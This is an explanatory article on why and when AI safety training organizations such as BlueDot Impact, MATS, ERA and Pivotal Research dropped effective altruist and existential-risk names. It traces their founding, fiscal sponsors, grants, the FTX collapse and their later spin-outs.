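# The renaming of AI safety training organizations away from effective altruist and existential-risk labels

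## What did the old labels mean, and which organizations dropped them?

From 2022 onwards, several organizations that train people to work on AI safety (keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) adopted names containing neither "effective altruism" nor "existential risk". The best known are BlueDot Impact, MATS, ERA and Pivotal Research. All four developed in or close to the effective altruism movement, and a newcomer could once tell this from the name of the programme or of the group that ran it.

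Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. The term also covers the network of groups and charities its members have built, which work on many different problems. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* lists four broad areas that EA Funds, a grant-making project within the network, gave money to in 2024: extreme poverty, animal wellbeing, the EA community itself and the long-run future.

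Existential risk belongs to the last of these areas. It is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would fall under the definition, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Global catastrophic risk is the broader term, for a risk of very large worldwide harm whether or not it threatens extinction: a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would count. The training organizations did not always keep the two apart. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI, after the country code for Switzerland) had the narrower term in its name and the broader one in its statement of purpose, as EA Forum's *Swiss Existential Risk Initiative* shows. (The EA Forum is the movement's main discussion site, where users also maintain reference entries on organizations.)

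### Courses and fellowships

A training organization here means one that runs courses or mentored research fellowships to bring people into AI safety work. The demands on participants differ greatly between the two formats.

A course is part-time and mostly online. BlueDot Impact designed its early 2023 alignment course to take about four hours a week, so that participants could keep their jobs or continue their studies. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend.) The course consisted of eight weeks of reading and small-group video discussion, followed by a four-week project. Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, had written the curriculum. The organizers grouped participants by their experience of machine learning, and a facilitator with some knowledge of the field led each group. The format scales well. BlueDot Impact reported in *Who we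 are* that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022, and estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula to run their own courses.

A fellowship lasts a whole summer and takes far fewer people. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) offered a paid, in-person research placement of ten weeks, according to EA Forum's *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*. Its successor, ERA, planned eight weeks for 2023, with a mentor for each project and free accommodation in Cambridge. Pivotal Research later settled on nine weeks in London. Fellows write a research paper or scope out a new venture. More than 60% of the 2022 Cambridge fellows were undergraduates. One reader who commented on ERA's announcement said the 2022 round drew 650 applications for 24 places.

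### What an applicant or donor could infer from a name

Around 2021, an "EA" name identified the organizer more than the subject. "Effective Altruism" with a place name meant a local branch of the movement, one of many. In the year to June 2024, the movement's central organization was still supporting more than 100 organizers of university groups, according to Effective Ventures. An applicant would have expected a community with a shared way of choosing problems, but could not have told from the name which problem a course covered. The Cambridge team that ran the AI course also ran one on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), which have little in common with AI except that effective altruists consider both subjects important.

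Applicants sometimes saw a course's name before they saw the organization's label. The AI course had its own website and title, AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. BlueDot Impact explained in late 2022 that such course websites were more public-facing than the organization's name. Some people probably signed up for a course on AI without thinking much about who had organized it.

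An "existential risk" name was more specific about subject matter, but it was not limited to AI. The Cambridge fellowship covered AI safety, biosecurity, climate change, nuclear war and a category for other risks. CERI deliberately wrote a long application form that made applicants explore the research field before they were accepted or rejected. Several told the organizers that they had learnt something about existential risk from filling it in. One commenter recalled spending hours reading the research agendas of different risk fields to write a proposal, and thought the time was well spent.

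An existential-risk name did not signal distance from effective altruism. CHERI was a project of Effective Altruism Switzerland. In Cambridge, the same people moved between the two kinds of group. Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) introduces its guest as a co-founder of BlueDot, the biosecurity adviser to CERI and the previous executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge. Donors could also classify a fellowship under either heading. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of these programmes (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), recommended a grant of $822,620 for the 2023 Cambridge fellowship. *Existential Risk Alliance*, the grant record of Good Ventures, the foundation that made the award, lists it under growing and empowering the EA community. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes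 the same grant as serving the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction.

The existential-risk initiatives also had very similar acronyms. Besides CERI and CHERI, there were SERI at Stanford, BERI in Berkeley and LERI. They were separate groups, but outsiders mixed them up.

### Fiscal sponsors, and two organizations with one name

A new course or fellowship usually begins under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status, bank account and administration to a project that is not a legal entity. Donors pay the sponsor and earmark the money for the project. The sponsor employs the staff, signs the contracts and files the accounts. The project's director runs the work day to day, but the sponsor's trustees are legally responsible for it. A project's public name may therefore give no indication of who is legally responsible.

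A spin-out ends this arrangement by moving the project out of its parent or fiscal sponsor into a legal entity with its own board. A spin-out and a name change can each happen without the other.

The most important sponsor here is Effective Ventures (EV). EV explains in *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* that its name is an umbrella term for two legally separate charities, one British and one American, which sponsor projects and handle their operations. Both charities were formerly named Centre for Effective Altruism (the American one with "USA Inc." at the end). So was one of their projects, the team that runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and manages its online forum. The board renamed the umbrella to end the confusion, and the project kept the name Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

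EV Ops, the umbrella's operations team, mentioned the change in passing in a post about its own new name. Readers asked whether they had understood correctly. A reply confirmed that they had, and explained that the organizers had not wanted to make much of the change because most people associated "CEA" with the project that was keeping the name. The post probably dates from September 2022. In it, the team said it had left CEA at the end of the previous year and had spent about nine months expanding since. A commenter also called Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX, one of the largest funders in EA, which suggests the comment was written before FTX collapsed that November. In documents from before that autumn, "Centre for Effective Altruism" can mean either the charity or the project.

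FTX filed for bankruptcy in the United States in November 2022 after failing to pay customers who wanted their money back. Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist and donor. His FTX Foundation, one of the British charity's funders, filed for bankruptcy protection the same month. The FTX Future Fund, through which he had financed work on the long-term future, ended, and before the month was out Rethink Priorities, a research organization in the movement, was appealing for new donors. Effective Ventures later reached a settlement with the bankruptcy estate that cost the British charity £3.34 million.

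In November 2023 the trustees of the British charity decided to spin out all the projects it sponsored and then wind the charity down. They expected the spin-outs to take one to two years. BlueDot Impact completed its exit on 29 February 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which also runs research fellowships, became legally independent on 15 November 2024 without changing its name.

### The renamings

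The table lists the changes among the training organizations. Its last column shows whether an organization changed its name, its team founded a new organization, or a programme left its host.

| Old name | New name | Date announced | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses of Effective Altruism Cambridge (AGI Safety Fundamentals, Alternative Protein Fundamentals) | BlueDot Impact | Autumn 2022; in public use by 30 November | New body, founded by the old team |
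| CERI Fellowship | ERA Fellowship, run by the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) | 13 December 2022 | Programme leaving its host |
| Existential Risk Alliance | ERA | Gradual, from 2023 | Same body, shorter name |
| SERI MATS | MATS | During 2023 | Programme leaving its host, at least in name |
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) | Pivotal Research | Between 27 March 2023 and 3 April 2024 | Same body, new name |

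ERA's date is the most certain of these, because the index of posts at EA Forum (2022) lists its announcement on the evening of 13 December.

BlueDot Impact says it was founded in August 2022. The announcement came later, because BlueDot's reply to a reader's question beneath it referred back to discussions of the name in "August and September of this year". By 30 November a podcast was presenting Erwan as a co-founder, and the course call of 13 December pointed readers to the announcement. The decision to set up a new organization under a new name therefore preceded the FTX collapse, even if many people first heard of it afterwards.

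In posts listed in EA Forum's *Pivotal Research*, Tobias Häberli invited applications for the CHERI fellowship on 27 March 2023 and for the Pivotal fellowship on 3 April 2024, so the name changed between those dates. MATS, which pairs trainees with established alignment researchers, only dropped the Stanford initiative's initials from the front of its name.

The team that had run EA Cambridge's courses created BlueDot Impact as a new organization so that they could work only on the courses. Saying that EA Cambridge "became" BlueDot Impact is serviceable shorthand, but EA Cambridge did not change its name. In December 2022, BlueDot Impact described itself as having "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism", meaning that it had separated from the local group. It was still a sponsored project of Effective Ventures, the charity formerly named the Centre for Effective Altruism, and spun out of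 that charity more than fourteen months later.

ERA's case is different because its host organization survived under the old name. CERI, founded in April 2021, had grown to support several projects, some run by students and others by students and full-time staff together. Under the plan of December 2022, the fellowship went to ERA, and CERI went back to being a University of Cambridge student group. But the organizers also described this split as a renaming. In the announcement, they explained why they were choosing to "rename CERI to ERA", and in an introduction to the work of its 2023 fellows, ERA called itself "previously known as CERI" and gave 2021 as the year it was established. Taken literally, these descriptions would make the student group and the fellowship the same organization.

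The December 2022 renaming also kept the existential-risk label. It dropped "Cambridge" from the organization's name, but ERA stood for Existential Risk Alliance, and the announcement put existential risk at the centre of its mission. The full name was still current a year later, when a user last edited the EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* page on 26 December 2023. In March 2024, the call for that summer's programme used the name "Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship", and Open Philanthropy now adds "now ERA" to the longer name. The organization thus dropped the label in two steps, first replacing a descriptive name with an acronym for another descriptive name, then keeping only the three letters.

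## How did EA Cambridge's courses become BlueDot Impact?

BlueDot Impact began as a set of part-time courses run by a few people in EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. One of them, Dewi Erwan, had developed prototype courses on several global problems and needed someone to run the one on AI safety. He found Jamie Bernardi, a physics graduate who had spent two years as a machine learning engineer at a Cambridge start-up. Bernardi had left that job with a grant to research safe AI and hoped to do a PhD.

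In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalled that he started running the AI course in 2021 and meant to continue his research alongside it. He had taken four years to reach the forefront of the field, and he thought newcomers needed a faster way in. Demand then grew so sharply that the courses became his main occupation. He said this demand led the team to found BlueDot Impact in August 2022, with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The third founder, Will Saunter, had attended the same college.

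### Why the team left EA Cambridge

Erwan announced BlueDot Impact on the EA Forum, introducing its founders as the team mainly responsible for earlier rounds of AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alternative Protein Fundamentals. He explained the separation in one sentence, saying they had created a new organization to "focus solely on the courses".

Bernardi's and Erwan's explanations are compatible, and both are practical. A local group has to look after its members, many of them students, and organize talks and dinners, while most people who take an online course never visit Cambridge. According to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, the AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022, all of whom needed a place in a discussion group and a facilitator. The people running it understandably no longer wanted to run a city group as well.

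The rest of the announcement described the team's work on the courses. The team had spent several months working with education specialists to make the discussion sessions more engaging, and had documented how it designed courses for participants and facilitators to see. It had also built systems to help participants meet useful contacts, and had collected opportunities for them to pursue afterwards. It had been hiring people who could keep the courses going long term.

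Erwan said the courses would help people pursue "high-impact careers" and work on the world's most pressing problems, which is how effective altruists usually talk about choosing a job. He did not criticize effective altruism or EA Cambridge, and he did not say that the old label had put applicants off.

### How the founders chose the name

Erwan did not explain in the announcement why the organization's name did not include "effective altruism". He discussed the name only when a reader asked about it, replying that he had started thinking about alternatives in summer 2021 and that the team had considered many since then. BlueDot Impact was the overwhelming favourite among both the team and the people they surveyed.

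Erwan's reply did not say how many people the team had surveyed, whether they were effective altruists or potential applicants, or which other names they had seen. The survey is evidence that respondents preferred BlueDot Impact to the other candidates, but it is no evidence about "Effective Altruism Cambridge" unless that was one of them. BlueDot Impact did not exist in summer 2021, so by "alternative" Erwan probably meant an alternative to a name the team already used, either the group's or a course's. If so, he was open to replacing that name more than a year before FTX failed.

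The project had practical grounds for changing its name that were unrelated to the movement's reputation. "Cambridge" poorly described an online course with participants elsewhere. A name with "AI" in it would not have covered alternative proteins, or the course on catastrophic biological risks that Hear This Idea listed as "coming soon" in November 2022. Erwan stressed in the same reply that the project taught courses on many different global problems, but he did not present any of this as the reason for the name, so its role in the change is a plausible inference.

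The founders may also have thought that "effective altruism" would deter some applicants. Erwan gave no hint of this, but he was writing for effective altruists and might not have wanted to tell them, so his silence is only weak evidence against it.

### Before or after the FTX collapse?

The exact date of the announcement is uncertain. It came after the September discussions of the name, and the course call already linked to it by 12 to 15 December, but it is not among the EA Forum posts listed for those days. FTX filed for bankruptcy about midway between the September discussions and the course call.

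The uncertainty about the announcement's date matters more for explaining its wording than for explaining the name, which the team was already discussing before FTX failed. Erwan might have left effective altruism out of the announcement simply because the bankruptcy had made the subject painful, but that explanation fails if the announcement appeared in October, before the scandal.

Erwan's other public appearance that autumn was in a podcast episode of 30 November, where he discussed setting up BlueDot Impact and the skills missing from the EA community. The episode's notes also list a section on EA community building, including outreach. He may have recorded the conversation before the collapse, but his willingness to appear as BlueDot's co-founder and discuss recruiting for EA in the same episode does not suggest that he was distancing himself from the movement.

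### The other BlueDot

The announcement drew six comments. Two were congratulations, and the rest concerned a name clash with another project called BlueDot, which worked in biosecurity (protection against dangerous pathogens). A reader asked why the team had chosen the name anyway. None of the comments was about the missing EA label.

Erwan replied that he did not expect the clash to cause significant problems. The team had discussed it with the other BlueDot, and had also consulted advisers inside and outside biosecurity. He then gave reasons why people would be able to tell the two apart:

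- BlueDot Impact was an education project with courses on several subjects.
- The course websites were at that time more visible than the organization's own brand, though this might change.
- The team always said "BlueDot Impact" in full, and its visual design was very different.

Another reader asked whether "discussed" meant that the other BlueDot had agreed or that it had objected and been overruled. Nobody from the team answered in the thread. Someone with both BlueDots in their biosecurity network commented that they were "a little annoyed".

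The exchange shows that the founders knew the name would confuse people in one of their own fields and accepted that drawback. This suggests that they were strongly attached to the name BlueDot Impact or strongly wanted some new name, but the thread doesn't show which.

### From Effective Ventures to a separate company

The courses stayed within effective altruism's institutions after leaving EA Cambridge. BlueDot Impact became a project of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), part of the movement's main umbrella charity. The foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* lists William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, as a trustee until September 2023. As with any sponsored project, BlueDot's own team made the daily decisions, so there is no reason to think that MacAskill helped shape the syllabus, but the foundation's board was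 ultimately responsible for the project.

On 13 December 2023, Zachary Robinson announced in Effective Ventures' *EV updates* that the trustees had decided in November to spin out every project. He also announced the settlement with the FTX bankruptcy estate. The British and American charities had together paid back about $26.8 million, all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Robinson wrote that, with that matter closed, they planned to "decentralize the effective altruism ecosystem".

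He argued that the umbrella structure had made it easy to start projects, but that the events of 2022 had exposed the drawbacks of having so many in one place. Many of the projects were now well established, and he thought they would benefit from legal arrangements suited to their own needs. He expected some friction while they learnt to run their own operations, but thought the movement would be more resilient afterwards.

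Readers added more detail about those drawbacks. Several organizations within one charity share legal liability, so a project that takes risks can endanger one that needs to avoid them. One commenter argued that the arrangement forced either too much caution on some projects or too much risk on others. The commenter also doubted whether part-time, volunteer trustees could properly oversee so many projects, each with its own chief executive. Another pointed out that misconduct at a sponsored project would damage effective altruism as a whole, and that misconduct among the movement's leaders would damage the projects.

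One reader suspected that the spin-outs were a response to pressure from the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales and had opened an inquiry into the British charity after FTX failed. Rob Gledhill, who became the charity's chief executive the following month, replied that the regulator had not encouraged the spin-outs and that the charity was not acting in anticipation of anything the regulator might do. The reader withdrew the suggestion.

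Another asked whether the EA brand's poor reputation was behind the decision. A commenter replied that this was unlikely, because the largest organizations leaving were openly part of effective altruism, including the Centre for Effective Altruism; 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice; and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate a share of their income. BlueDot's spin-out on 29 February 2024 is weak evidence of a deliberate break with the movement, mainly because the trustees had decided that every project would leave, whether or not it wanted to distance itself from effective altruism. Longview, which advises philanthropists, had completed its exit four weeks before BlueDot, and Giving What We Can followed in August.

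However, *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*, an entry in Companies House, Britain's official register of companies, gives the date of incorporation as 27 June 2023, about five months before the trustees' decision. The founders had therefore taken at least one step towards legal independence while Effective Ventures was still officially their permanent home, though registering a company in Britain is cheap and commits nobody to using it. They may have wanted to leave anyway. Effective Ventures had also been reviewing its structure since shortly after the FTX collapse, and the founders may have guessed the outcome.

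Even if the founders did want to leave early, they may not have wanted to leave effective altruism. One commenter on Robinson's post complained that people were underrating the ordinary bureaucratic reasons to become a separate organization. A growing course provider that hires staff and signs contracts would have many such reasons.

The new body is a private company limited by guarantee, a form many British non-profits use. It has no shareholders, and its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it is wound up. Companies House's *People for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)* lists four directors. Bernardi, Saunter and Erwan (under his full name, Dewi Erwan Humphreys) have been directors since the company was incorporated, and Connor Campbell joined them on 1 July 2025. Joshua Axford became company secretary in November 2023, and no director or secretary has resigned.

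The spin-out transferred authority from the trustees of a large EA charity to a company whose only directors, until mid-2025, were the three founders. BlueDot Impact became more independent of effective altruism's central institutions, but it also lost a board of outsiders who could overrule the people running it.

### Founders, staff and location

Erwan is now chief executive. BlueDot Impact lists only one other co-founder in its leadership, so either Bernardi or Saunter has apparently stepped back from management. Both remain directors, who are legally responsible for the company but need not work there. In autumn 2023 Bernardi was still leading the AI safety work and keeping the course up to date with help from researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere. He was also pleased with a recent project to teach British policymakers who were preparing AI regulation.

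The organization moved to London in 2023, so any name with "Cambridge" in it would have been out of date within about a year of the founding, regardless of effective altruism's reputation. It made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It has 20 staff, most of them in London and San Francisco, and plans to grow to 50 within a year. It also runs in-person programmes and has awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects.

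BlueDot Impact's leadership has changed much less than its name or location. The man who led EA Cambridge leads BlueDot today, and the founders still hold three of the four board seats. There is no sign that any founder resigned in protest, as might be expected in a break with effective altruism.

### New course names

The courses kept their old names for some time after the organization changed its name. In December 2022, Bernardi and Richard Ngo published BlueDot Impact's call for applications to the "AGI Safety Fundamentals: Alignment Course", which had the same title under EA Cambridge.

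By autumn 2023, AGI Safety Fundamentals had become AI Safety Fundamentals. Bernardi used the new name in his article, even for the 2021 rounds, and did not explain the change. The audience may have been a factor. ChatGPT had brought AI safety into the headlines, as he noted, and a civil servant drafting rules for existing systems might have wondered what a course on AGI had to offer. In the same period, the planned course on what the podcast's notes called global catastrophic biological risks appeared as Biosecurity Fundamentals, also a plainer title.

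Alternative proteins are no longer among the courses on offer, which now cover AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Bernardi's article includes a photograph of him and Saunter flying to San Francisco to meet leaders in both AI and alternative proteins, so the subject still mattered to the founders at some point after they started working together.

The last step was to merge the websites, since each subject had its own. BlueDot Impact announced the merger after it had trained 3,500 people in 110 countries, a total it reached in 2024. It explained that maintaining several sites split its technical staff, that many students took courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and that a single brand would make the programmes' shared mission clearer. It also assured readers, some of whom evidently knew the courses but not who ran them, that this "isn't a change in ownership", since it had run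 the courses all along.

The merger made BlueDot Impact the name that applicants see first. This removed one of the safeguards Erwan had relied on in 2022, when he argued that the clash with the other BlueDot would matter little because the course sites were more prominent. The full name was another safeguard, but the organization now often shortens it to "BlueDot". The confusion has persisted, and in a more recent description of itself, BlueDot Impact tells readers in capital letters that it is not the Canadian company BlueDot, which tracks infectious diseases, or an AI note-taking app with the same name. The Canadian company is very probably the one that worried readers of the original announcement.

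### From high-impact careers to AI

The mission changed later and more gradually than the name. In 2022 it was general enough to cover almost any subject that effective altruists care about. When Open Philanthropy recorded a grant to the organization in 2023, it still described the courses as a way to help people increase the impact of their careers. That autumn, Bernardi wrote of problems that were "pressing but neglected". Effective altruists often compare problems partly by how neglected they are, on the theory that an extra person achieves more where few others are working. In its accounts for the year to June 2024, the British charity still described BlueDot's purpose in these general terms.

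When BlueDot Impact announced its merged website, it instead described its work as a response to catastrophic risks from emerging technologies. It described its past work the same way, and included Alternative Protein Fundamentals among the programmes it had developed for that purpose, although meat substitutes do not obviously fit it. The founders had started with a list of important problems linked mainly by effective altruism's way of choosing them, and had since settled on a narrower theme.

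By 2025 BlueDot Impact's focus had narrowed further. Good Ventures, in its record of a large three-year grant, describes the mission as building the workforce needed to "safely navigate transformative AI". Transformative AI is a common term for AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. BlueDot's current mission is to build "the workforce that protects humanity", which could include biosecurity, although the organization's description of its work begins with AI.

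The organization's name and focus therefore changed at different times and in different directions. When the founders dropped the EA name, they kept a mission that any local EA group could have adopted. Over the next three years they narrowed it to dangers to humanity as a whole, which had always been the subject of the existential-risk initiatives, but did not use the words "existential risk" in the mission. BlueDot Impact's subject matter today is closer to CERI's in 2021 than to EA Cambridge's.

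### What happened to EA Cambridge

EA Cambridge kept its name when the course team left, but changed it later. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the group's company was incorporated on 30 September 2021 as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC. A CIC, or community interest company, is a British form of company for social enterprises, which must use its assets for the benefit of a community. The company was registered with "effective altruism" in its legal name at the end of the same summer in which Erwan began to consider alternatives, so if he wanted the whole group to drop the label then, he did not succeed.

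Meridian Impact CIC continued as a separate company alongside BlueDot Impact, under different people. Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* records that Eve McCormick stepped down as a director in June 2023 and that Robert Harling joined the board and replaced her as the person with significant control, a legal term for whoever ultimately owns or controls a company. BlueDot's founders, none of whom appears in these changes, registered their own company later that month.

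The registrar certified the change of name to Meridian Impact CIC on 8 May 2024, about eighteen months after the FTX collapse and ten weeks after BlueDot Impact left Effective Ventures. The company is still active, and its registered office is on Sidney Street in central Cambridge.

Some months later, before its January 2025 programmes, Meridian introduced itself on the EA Forum as "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge". It offers a free workspace with 30 standing desks and runs lectures, AI role-play games and regular pizza evenings. It has more than 100 members, including students, researchers and think-tank staff. Many are interested in AI safety, but others work on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare or progress studies (research into what drives scientific and economic advance). Meridian also hosts and supports new projects, as EA Cambridge once did with the courses.

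Meridian gave no reason for its new name in that post. It was still open about wanting effective altruists as members, writing that there were probably "plenty of EAs" in the city who had not yet found it. It addressed "impact-focused people" in the same sentence, and a neutral name suits a workspace that wants both groups. Of the two organizations that came out of EA Cambridge, Meridian was the later to drop the label and the only one that literally changed its name. It stayed in the city and still caters to the whole range of EA interests.

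## Why did SERI MATS become MATS, and who ran it afterwards?

SERI MATS took its prefix from its first host, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The organizers apparently never announced or explained their decision to drop it.

### A trial run by a Stanford initiative

SERI launched on 15 May 2020, according to EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Several Stanford bodies, including the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), founded it with "the existing local effective altruism community", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020). The founders planned a speaker series and stipends for undergraduate summer research, which Open Philanthropy would fund. SERI's name did not indicate that effective altruists had helped to found it.

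In late October 2021 SERI began a six-week trial of a new programme with Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who did all the mentoring. He and two organizers described it in an announcement on 5 December, copied in Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. In the last stage, each participant chose an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a site for technical discussion of alignment), then explained it more clearly and extended it. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of these essays in the two weeks after the announcement. Hubinger would use them to judge who could go on to do original research with a mentor.

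MATS stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML is machine learning. This matched the organizers' stated goal of getting more people to work on alignment theory. During 2023 the organizers added an ampersand, making it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which treats theory as a subject alongside alignment. Rocket, Gil and colleagues used the new version in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*. They reported that about a third of that summer's final projects were evaluations or demonstrations, and a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. By then "alignment theory" poorly described much of the scholars' work, though that may not be why the organizers changed the name.

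### When the prefix disappeared

The organizers still used the old name when they opened applications on 8 April 2023 in *SERI MATS—Summer 2023 Cohort*, and they recruited staff under it until 12 June. In its grant record for June, Open Philanthropy described MATS as SERI's programme.

Applications for the next round opened on 20 October 2023. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* called the programme "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The programme therefore dropped the SERI prefix from its recruitment posts between mid-June and that date, around the time of its fourth cohort and at least seven months after FTX failed.

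The organizers had not finished the change by the start of November. Drew (2023), the community manager of MATS, used the new name and linked to a new website in a message to a mailing list for theoretical computer scientists, but his e-mail address still contained "serimats". The retrospective on the summer cohort introduced the programme as "formerly SERI MATS". By the following spring, *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* no longer mentioned the old name in its opening. The old name still appears in places, such as a former scholar's biography on the MATS alumni page.

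In the October call, the organizers mentioned the old name in brackets but gave no reason for dropping it, and no commenter asked for one. One commenter calculated that scholars' weekly stipend would be 41% lower than the year before. The founders of BlueDot Impact had answered questions about their name, but the MATS organizers' reasons for changing theirs can only be inferred from the circumstances.

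### Who received the grants

The programme was named after SERI, but Open Philanthropy paid its grants for MATS to other organisations, mainly the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handles money and administration for university research groups. The table is based on Open Philanthropy's grant records.

| Date and purpose of grants | Recipient | Partner named in the record |
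|---|---|---|
| November 2021, first grants | BERI | SERI |
| April 2022, second cohort | BERI | SERI |
| October 2022, programme in London | Conjecture | SERI |
| Late 2022, third cohort | BERI and AI Safety Support | SERI |
| April 2023, London extension of the third cohort | Conjecture | SERI |
| June 2023, fourth cohort | BERI, with a separate grant to AI Safety Support | SERI |
| November 2023 | BERI | AI Safety Support |
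| After November 2023 | MATS Research | None |

Open Philanthropy recommended the 2021 grants to BERI for its collaboration with SERI on a two-month programme for students. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, which covers the second cohort, uses much the same wording. BERI acted much like a fiscal sponsor, though the records call it a collaborator. It also employed or contracted the staff MATS recruited for summer 2023, including the community manager and the office manager.

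More organisations became involved as the programme grew. For the third cohort, Open Philanthropy supported BERI again and recommended grants to AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field. AI Safety Support paid the scholars' stipends in winter 2023–24. Conjecture, an AI company in London, received two grants because part of the programme took place there. The second, described in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023), paid for scholars to continue their projects in London after the main programme in Berkeley.

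In its November 2023 record, Open Philanthropy describes a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and does not mention SERI. The money still went to BERI, so a charity with "Existential Risk" in its name was handling grants for MATS after the programme had dropped "SERI". This is weak evidence against the idea that the organizers wanted to avoid the phrase "existential risk" entirely, because applicants had little reason to notice which charity received the grants.

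The next grants went directly to MATS Research, the programme's own legal entity, according to Open Philanthropy's records. Its fundraising page, *MATS Research*, lists it as a 501(c)(3) organization, the American tax category for charities, and the programme now has a British entity too. Like BlueDot Impact, MATS was using its new name before it received grants independently.

### Why the host's name could not stay

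The SERI prefix showed who ran the programme. In 2022, SERI itself invited applications. By April 2023 the organizers were calling MATS a "joint initiative" of SERI and BERI, and in October they mentioned SERI only to give the old name. Neither side seems to have announced a separation, but these descriptions and the grant records leave little doubt that there was one.

A programme that has left its host can hardly keep the host's name. Applicants and donors would reasonably assume that a Stanford initiative still chose the scholars and was responsible for their welfare. SERI would also have taken some of the blame for problems it had no power to prevent. The same would be true if the host's name didn't mention existential risk, for example if it were called the Stanford Physics Initiative.

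In an exchange beneath the April 2023 call, an applicant from abroad asked the organizers for the form for a J-1 visa, which officials had requested at a visa interview. American universities routinely sponsor this exchange-visitor visa for visiting students and researchers. The organizers replied that MATS was an educational seminar and independent research programme and could not offer J-1 visas. There is no sign that the name caused the misunderstanding, but SERI MATS was not a Stanford programme despite having Stanford in its name, and it could not provide a form that a university department probably could have.

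The programme's location also made the SERI prefix awkward. Scholars worked in Berkeley, across San Francisco Bay from Stanford, and many later moved to London.

The renaming is therefore poor evidence that MATS wanted to distance itself from existential risk. The organizers would have had to drop "SERI" after the separation even if they had been proud of the name. They might have separated partly to get rid of the label, but nobody involved has said publicly who wanted the separation or why. The organizers also didn't behave as if the old name embarrassed them. They kept the rest of it and reminded readers of the connection to SERI for months. In the December retrospective, they wrote that they mainly chose mentors whose research had a high chance of "reducing catastrophic risk from AI".

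### From SERI researcher to chief executive

The leadership changed in 2022, well before the name did. On 27 April, Kidd, Warlop and Z (2022), in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, invited applications for the second cohort. Victor Warlop and "Oliver Z" are almost certainly the organizers who signed the 2021 announcement with Hubinger as "Victor W" and "ozhang". Ryan Kidd was new. On 8 October, Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, opened the third round, with Christian Smith in place of Oliver. Neither Warlop nor Oliver is on the team in 2026.

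Kidd and Smith now run MATS, which lists Kidd as chief executive, president and co-founder. He completed a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland and did independent alignment research for SERI. Smith, the chief operating officer, studied particle physics and pedagogy at Stanford and had organized other educational programmes. MATS also lists him as a co-founder, but neither man signed the first announcement, so "co-founder" probably refers to founding the organization and not the 2021 trial.

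The leadership did not change when "SERI" was dropped from the name. Kidd and Smith had been writing the calls for applications since the previous autumn, and both helped write the December 2023 retrospective. Two more of its six authors, Juan Gil and Laura Vaughan, apparently still lead programme and research teams at MATS.

The organization around them is much larger, with about 70 staff, offices in Berkeley and London, and separate heads of security and recruitment. Several senior people came from ordinary companies, including a former executive of the online bank Monzo and a scientist who spent a decade at Uber. Others have a background in effective altruism. At least six staff biographies mention the movement by name, including that of a former president of Columbia University's EA group.

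The board appears to have four members:

- the AI programme director of Longview Philanthropy
- Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat who now runs a policy organization in Washington
- Connor Campbell, who runs a biodefence company and chairs the board of BlueDot Impact
- Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organization Redwood Research.

Only the Longview director's biography mentions a seat on the MATS board. The other three people are listed after the director at the end of the team page and have jobs elsewhere, so they are very probably board members too.

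If so, the founders of MATS, unlike BlueDot Impact's, answer to a board from outside the staff. The board is less independent of the AI safety field. Shlegeris was a mentor for the winter 2023–24 cohort, and Campbell sits with Kidd on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI, which Kidd and Smith co-founded. Kidd also advises Pivotal Research. The renamed organizations are legally separate, but some of the same people help run or advise them.

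### From alignment theory to safety and security

The organizers changed their description of the programme at about the same time as its name. In April 2023 they wrote that the main goal was to help scholars develop as "alignment researchers". In October they repeated the sentence with "AI safety researchers" instead. They also changed their name for the community that scholars would meet from the "Berkeley alignment research community" to the "Berkeley AI safety research community".

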